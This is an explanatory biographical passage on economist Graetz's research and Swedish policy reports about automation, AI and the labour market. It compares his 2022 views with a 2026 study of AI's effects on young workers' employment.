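Graetz has also studied Sweden's university admission test, which applicants can use instead of their school grades. *Family background and the responses to higher SAT scores* (2023), written with Öckert and Nordström Skans, uses cut-offs in the test's scoring to measure how students respond when a slightly higher score gives them more choice. Students with highly educated parents changed when, where and what they studied. Very talented students whose parents had little education became more likely to go to university and to graduate. Most of them went to programmes and institutions that would have accepted them with the lower score, and Swedish universities charge them no tuition fees, so neither entry requirements nor fees explain why they would not have gone otherwise.

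## What has he advised on policy and said about artificial intelligence?

Graetz has written two policy reports alone and two with colleagues. These reports and a 2022 interview contain most of what he has said about artificial intelligence, and they are about its effects on jobs and pay.

### Has automation outpaced the creation of new work?

New technology takes over some tasks and creates others, such as web design and transplant surgery. Graetz wrote *Labor Demand in the Past, Present, and Future* for the European Commission in 2019. In it, he asked whether technology had taken over tasks faster than it had created them in recent decades.

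He looked at the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. It links pay to output:

growth of average wages = growth of output per worker + growth of the labour share

If output per worker grows by 1.5 per cent a year and the labour share shrinks by 0.5 per cent a year, wages grow by only 1 per cent. Between 1987 and 2007, employees' share fell by 2 to 3 percentage points in France, Italy, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States, and by about 8 points in Germany.

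Wages may also lag behind productivity because business shifts towards industries that spend less of their income on wages, or because firms react to changes in the cost of machines and labour. Using a method developed by Acemoglu and Restrepo, Graetz estimated both effects and subtracted them to find the change in "task content", the balance between tasks lost to machines and new tasks for people. Over the 20 years, this change held wages back relative to productivity by about 10 per cent in five of the countries and by less than 5 per cent in France. He concluded that automation had outpaced the creation of new tasks. In the United States, the two had cancelled out between 1948 and 1987.

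A remainder can also include anything else the calculation missed. Graetz therefore checked whether task content had changed in the same industries on both sides of the Atlantic, as it should if firms everywhere were adopting similar machines. It had, though the link was modest. Changes in the labour share itself showed no such pattern. The main rival explanation is that firms gained market power and kept more of their income as profit. The method assumes perfect competition, so it can't test this directly, but Graetz thought market power was unlikely to produce the same pattern across countries.

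He recommended better forecasting. Governments predict employment in each occupation but make little effort to predict the total demand for labour, which matters greatly to people who lose their jobs. He cited an American study in which men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs lost about 1.5 years of earnings when unemployment was below 6 per cent, but almost 3 years when it was above 8 per cent.

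Graetz proposed prediction markets, in which people trade contracts whose value depends on a future event. For example, a contract could pay €1 if real wages in the European Union grow more slowly than productivity over five years. If it trades at 60 cents, traders put the chance at roughly 60 per cent. They have a reason to be honest and well informed because they lose money when they are wrong. But gambling laws may forbid such markets, and a contract that takes years to pay out may attract few traders.

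He trusted experts less, especially on human-level AI. They most often predicted that it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the forecast. Graetz suggested that this range was convenient because it made their work seem important without the risk of soon being proved wrong. He also thought that even if AI could do every existing task, firms would probably not find it profitable to automate them all, which fits his model with Feng.

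### How well has Sweden coped with new technology?

Graetz wrote his next report for the Swedish Fiscal Policy Council, a state body that assesses the government's tax and spending policies. *Technological change and the Swedish labor market* (Graetz, 2020), a slightly revised version of that report, reviews the previous three decades. Graetz found that Sweden had adapted well, with stable employment rates and rising wages for both low and high earners, and he saw no clear signs that this would change in the coming decades.

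In the United States, the extra pay that came with a four-year degree rose from about 50 per cent in 1980 to nearly 100 per cent in 2008. In Sweden it barely changed. The number of Swedish graduates had grown so much that their pay advantage should have fallen, so employers' demand for them must have risen too. Graetz thought that Swedish wage-setting had probably reduced the effect of technology on pay.

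He also compared 284 municipalities, estimating each one's exposure to robots from the industries in which its residents had worked in 1990. More exposed municipalities had slower job growth between 1995 and 2017, but they also differed in their schooling and industries. Among otherwise similar municipalities, an average increase in robots was instead associated with about 4 percentage points more employment growth. Graetz warned that this was a correlation and didn't show that robots created the jobs.

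Forecasts of automation varied widely. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 per cent of American employment was at risk. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn reduced the figure to 9 per cent by allowing for differences between jobs within the same occupation. Most forecasts suggested that less educated workers would continue to lose out, but Michael Webb expected AI to affect highly skilled workers more.

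Graetz considered a wide range of outcomes, from human-level AI within a few decades to stagnation if machine learning soon stopped improving much. ChatGPT appeared two years later, so early stagnation now looks like the worse of these two guesses. He made no specific policy proposal, but concluded that Sweden's labour-market institutions seemed well placed to handle disruption. His evidence supports this conclusion better for the past than for the future, because most of the forecasts he used closely resembled recent trends.

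### Who needs help when jobs disappear?

Graetz wrote his two joint reports for SNS, an independent, non-profit organisation that brings research to Swedish decision-makers. Its members are about 280 companies, public agencies and other organisations. Every year since 1974, SNS has appointed a few academics to its Economic Policy Council to study one question about the Swedish economy and advise politicians. The academics are responsible for the conclusions, and SNS takes no position on them.

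Peter Fredriksson chaired the 2023 council, whose other members were Graetz, Lena Hensvik and David Seim. They asked who gains and loses as industries and occupations grow and shrink, and how to help the losers. In *Structural Transformation of the Swedish Labor Market*, Fredriksson, Graetz and colleagues (2023) found that most people cope well. A typical layoff in Sweden has no lasting effect on earnings, but mass layoffs reduce earnings by about 20 per cent in the following year, and part of the loss lasts for many years. Older, less educated factory workers in rural areas tend to suffer most.

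Until then, new technology had mostly benefited the highly educated. To see whether AI might be different, the four economists used a measure that Webb had built from patents in 2018. A patent's title describes what the invention does, such as "record data". If an occupation's description contains the same verb and object, the invention might be able to do part of that job. Webb counted these matches separately for robots, ordinary software and AI.

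In the full Swedish report, *Strukturomvandling på svensk arbetsmarknad*, the economists combined this measure with data on who works in each occupation. Men, people under 30 and the less educated were most exposed to robots and software, which fits the job losses that had already occurred in Sweden. But highly educated people were more exposed to AI. The measure relies on American job descriptions and on patents from before ChatGPT, and a match between the two doesn't prove that a machine can replace a worker. Fredriksson and colleagues therefore wrote that the effect on graduates would depend on whether AI could do complex, analytical work.

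Saco, the Swedish confederation of graduate unions, later reported in *Mitt i skiftet* (2026) that most employees in Sweden work in occupations with relatively high exposure to AI, and that the highly educated and women are especially exposed. Exposure can also mean that AI helps people do their jobs.

Fredriksson, Graetz, Hensvik and Seim wanted the government to help people find new jobs instead of preserving old ones. They criticised a permanent subsidy for firms that cut working hours, because it could keep people in unproductive jobs. Their main proposals were:

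- **Start early.** Help should begin when workers receive notice. Older and less educated workers often overestimate their chances of finding a job, so they may not search hard enough at first.
- **Offer short, practical courses.** General education does little for older, less educated workers, who are less willing to take it and have fewer working years left to benefit. Short courses for occupations that need staff work better.
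- **Target the money.** Since October 2022, people with at least eight years of work behind them have been able to retrain on 80 per cent of their pay, up to a ceiling. The economists expected this scheme to miss those who most needed it and wanted a more targeted one.
- **Keep local offices.** The Public Employment Service had reduced its presence in rural areas, although personal help gets people into work faster. It was also using more AI to recommend jobs, and Fredriksson and colleagues weren't sure that this reached the people most in need.

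They also wanted more research on the job security councils, through which Swedish employers and unions help workers who have lost their jobs. The only study of the councils' effects had found that they didn't shorten unemployment but that people stayed longer in their next job.

These proposals are mainly for people who lost most from earlier changes. An accountant or lawyer whose work AI takes over may need different help, because a short vocational course would replace little of the value of a long education.

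### Can AI solve staff shortages in public services?

Graetz returned to the council in 2026 with Hensvik, Olof Åslund and the chair, Oskar Nordström Skans. They studied how Sweden could find enough staff for its schools, preschools, health care, elderly care, police and prisons, which they call the welfare sector. It makes up about a fifth of the labour market.

In *Staffing in the Welfare Sector*, Nordström Skans, Graetz and colleagues (2026) concluded that the sector can't both fill its jobs and keep expanding under current conditions. Its wages are the lowest in the European Union relative to the rest of the economy. It also can't easily recruit trained specialists from elsewhere, because they already earn three quarters of their income in the sector. The four economists recommended reserving specialists for work that needs their training, lowering the formal requirements for other tasks,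 and using the savings to raise pay where shortages are worst.

A Danish experiment shows how this can work. Researchers gave randomly chosen classrooms either an extra qualified teacher or an assistant without a teaching qualification, at the same cost. Pupils benefited from both, but more from the assistants, who were cheaper and could therefore work more hours.

The economists were less hopeful about AI, partly because of the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol. Suppose that 90 people work in an economy, 45 making cars and 45 caring for the elderly, and that each produces one unit. New machines then double what a car worker can make, while care takes as long as before. If people still want equal amounts of both, 30 workers will make 60 cars and 60 will provide 60 units of care. Care then employs a third more people than before. If people mainly wanted more cars, the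 shift would be smaller or could reverse.

AI can do fewer of the tasks in welfare jobs than in other jobs, so productivity may grow more slowly in welfare jobs. Nordström Skans and colleagues quote what Graetz said when SNS launched the report in January 2026: "Paradoxically, technological development may therefore worsen welfare recruitment problems."

In a shorter Swedish version, *Personalförsörjningen i välfärdssektorn*, the economists add that it is uncertain how the technology will develop, and that much depends on whether patients and other users accept AI services. If AI displaces educated workers elsewhere, some may move into welfare jobs. Nordström Skans and colleagues still want the sector to use AI, and suggest automating the tasks staff most dislike, which could make the jobs more attractive.

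### What did he say about AI in 2022?

Graetz spoke about AI and jobs more generally in a September 2022 interview for Uppsala University's *The technology shift*, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He said that new technology often raises average wages and was the main reason Swedish wages had grown by about 2 per cent a year after inflation. But some people lose their jobs, he said, and technology had probably widened the pay gap between low-skilled and high-skilled workers in the United States and Britain. He said Sweden had avoided this, most likely because its employers and unions negotiate collective agreements for whole industries.

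Graetz rejected the idea that the number of jobs is fixed and that every job a machine takes is therefore lost for good. People who earn money also spend it, which creates work for others. He said adapting could be hard in the short term but had never been a problem in the long term. His "big concern" was that technology might change too fast for people to keep up.

This is more optimistic than his Commission report, but the two are compatible, because the number of jobs can grow while workers receive a smaller share of what the economy produces. Long-term gains can also take a while to arrive. In his 2020 report, Graetz noted that new technology in the first half of the 19th century hurt many people without giving them better jobs or higher wages.

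Graetz states no position on AI regulation, catastrophic risks from AI, or AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend) in the interview or in the summaries and conclusions of his policy reports.

### Do his 2022 claims fit the evidence from 2026?

*Same Storm, Different Boats* (2026), by Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, is an early study of AI and young workers in Sweden. They used monthly records of every job in the country from 2019 to June 2025. Within each firm, they compared occupations with high and low exposure to AI, before and after ChatGPT appeared.

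By early 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 5.5 per cent relative to less exposed ones. For people aged 26 to 30 the fall was 4.9 per cent, while employment of people over 50 rose by 1.3 per cent. The average effect was more than twice as large for young women as for young men.

The study is consistent with Graetz's claim that there isn't a fixed number of jobs. Swedish job advertisements fell sharply, but the fall began when the central bank raised interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT was released. Lodefalk and colleagues conclude that AI has changed who employers hire, but not how many people they want overall.

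His concern about speed also looks reasonable. The gap for young workers was close to zero when ChatGPT appeared and has since widened at an increasing rate, but two and a half years of data can't show whether people will keep up. The study doesn't test his claims about wages, because it measures only employment. Collective agreements might contribute to the fall in hiring if they stop firms from paying beginners less, but that is speculation.

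The 2023 report made the reassuring point that occupations shrink partly because workers retire and young people avoid them. The results also complicate that point, because some beginners may have had no choice about staying out.

The evidence that AI caused the change isn't conclusive. Employment in the more exposed occupations was already following a slightly different path before ChatGPT, though the difference was small and would, if anything, hide a fall. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had appeared in July 2022, they found no effect, which makes AI a more likely cause. An American study found a similar decline among young workers, but a Finnish study using the same method found none.
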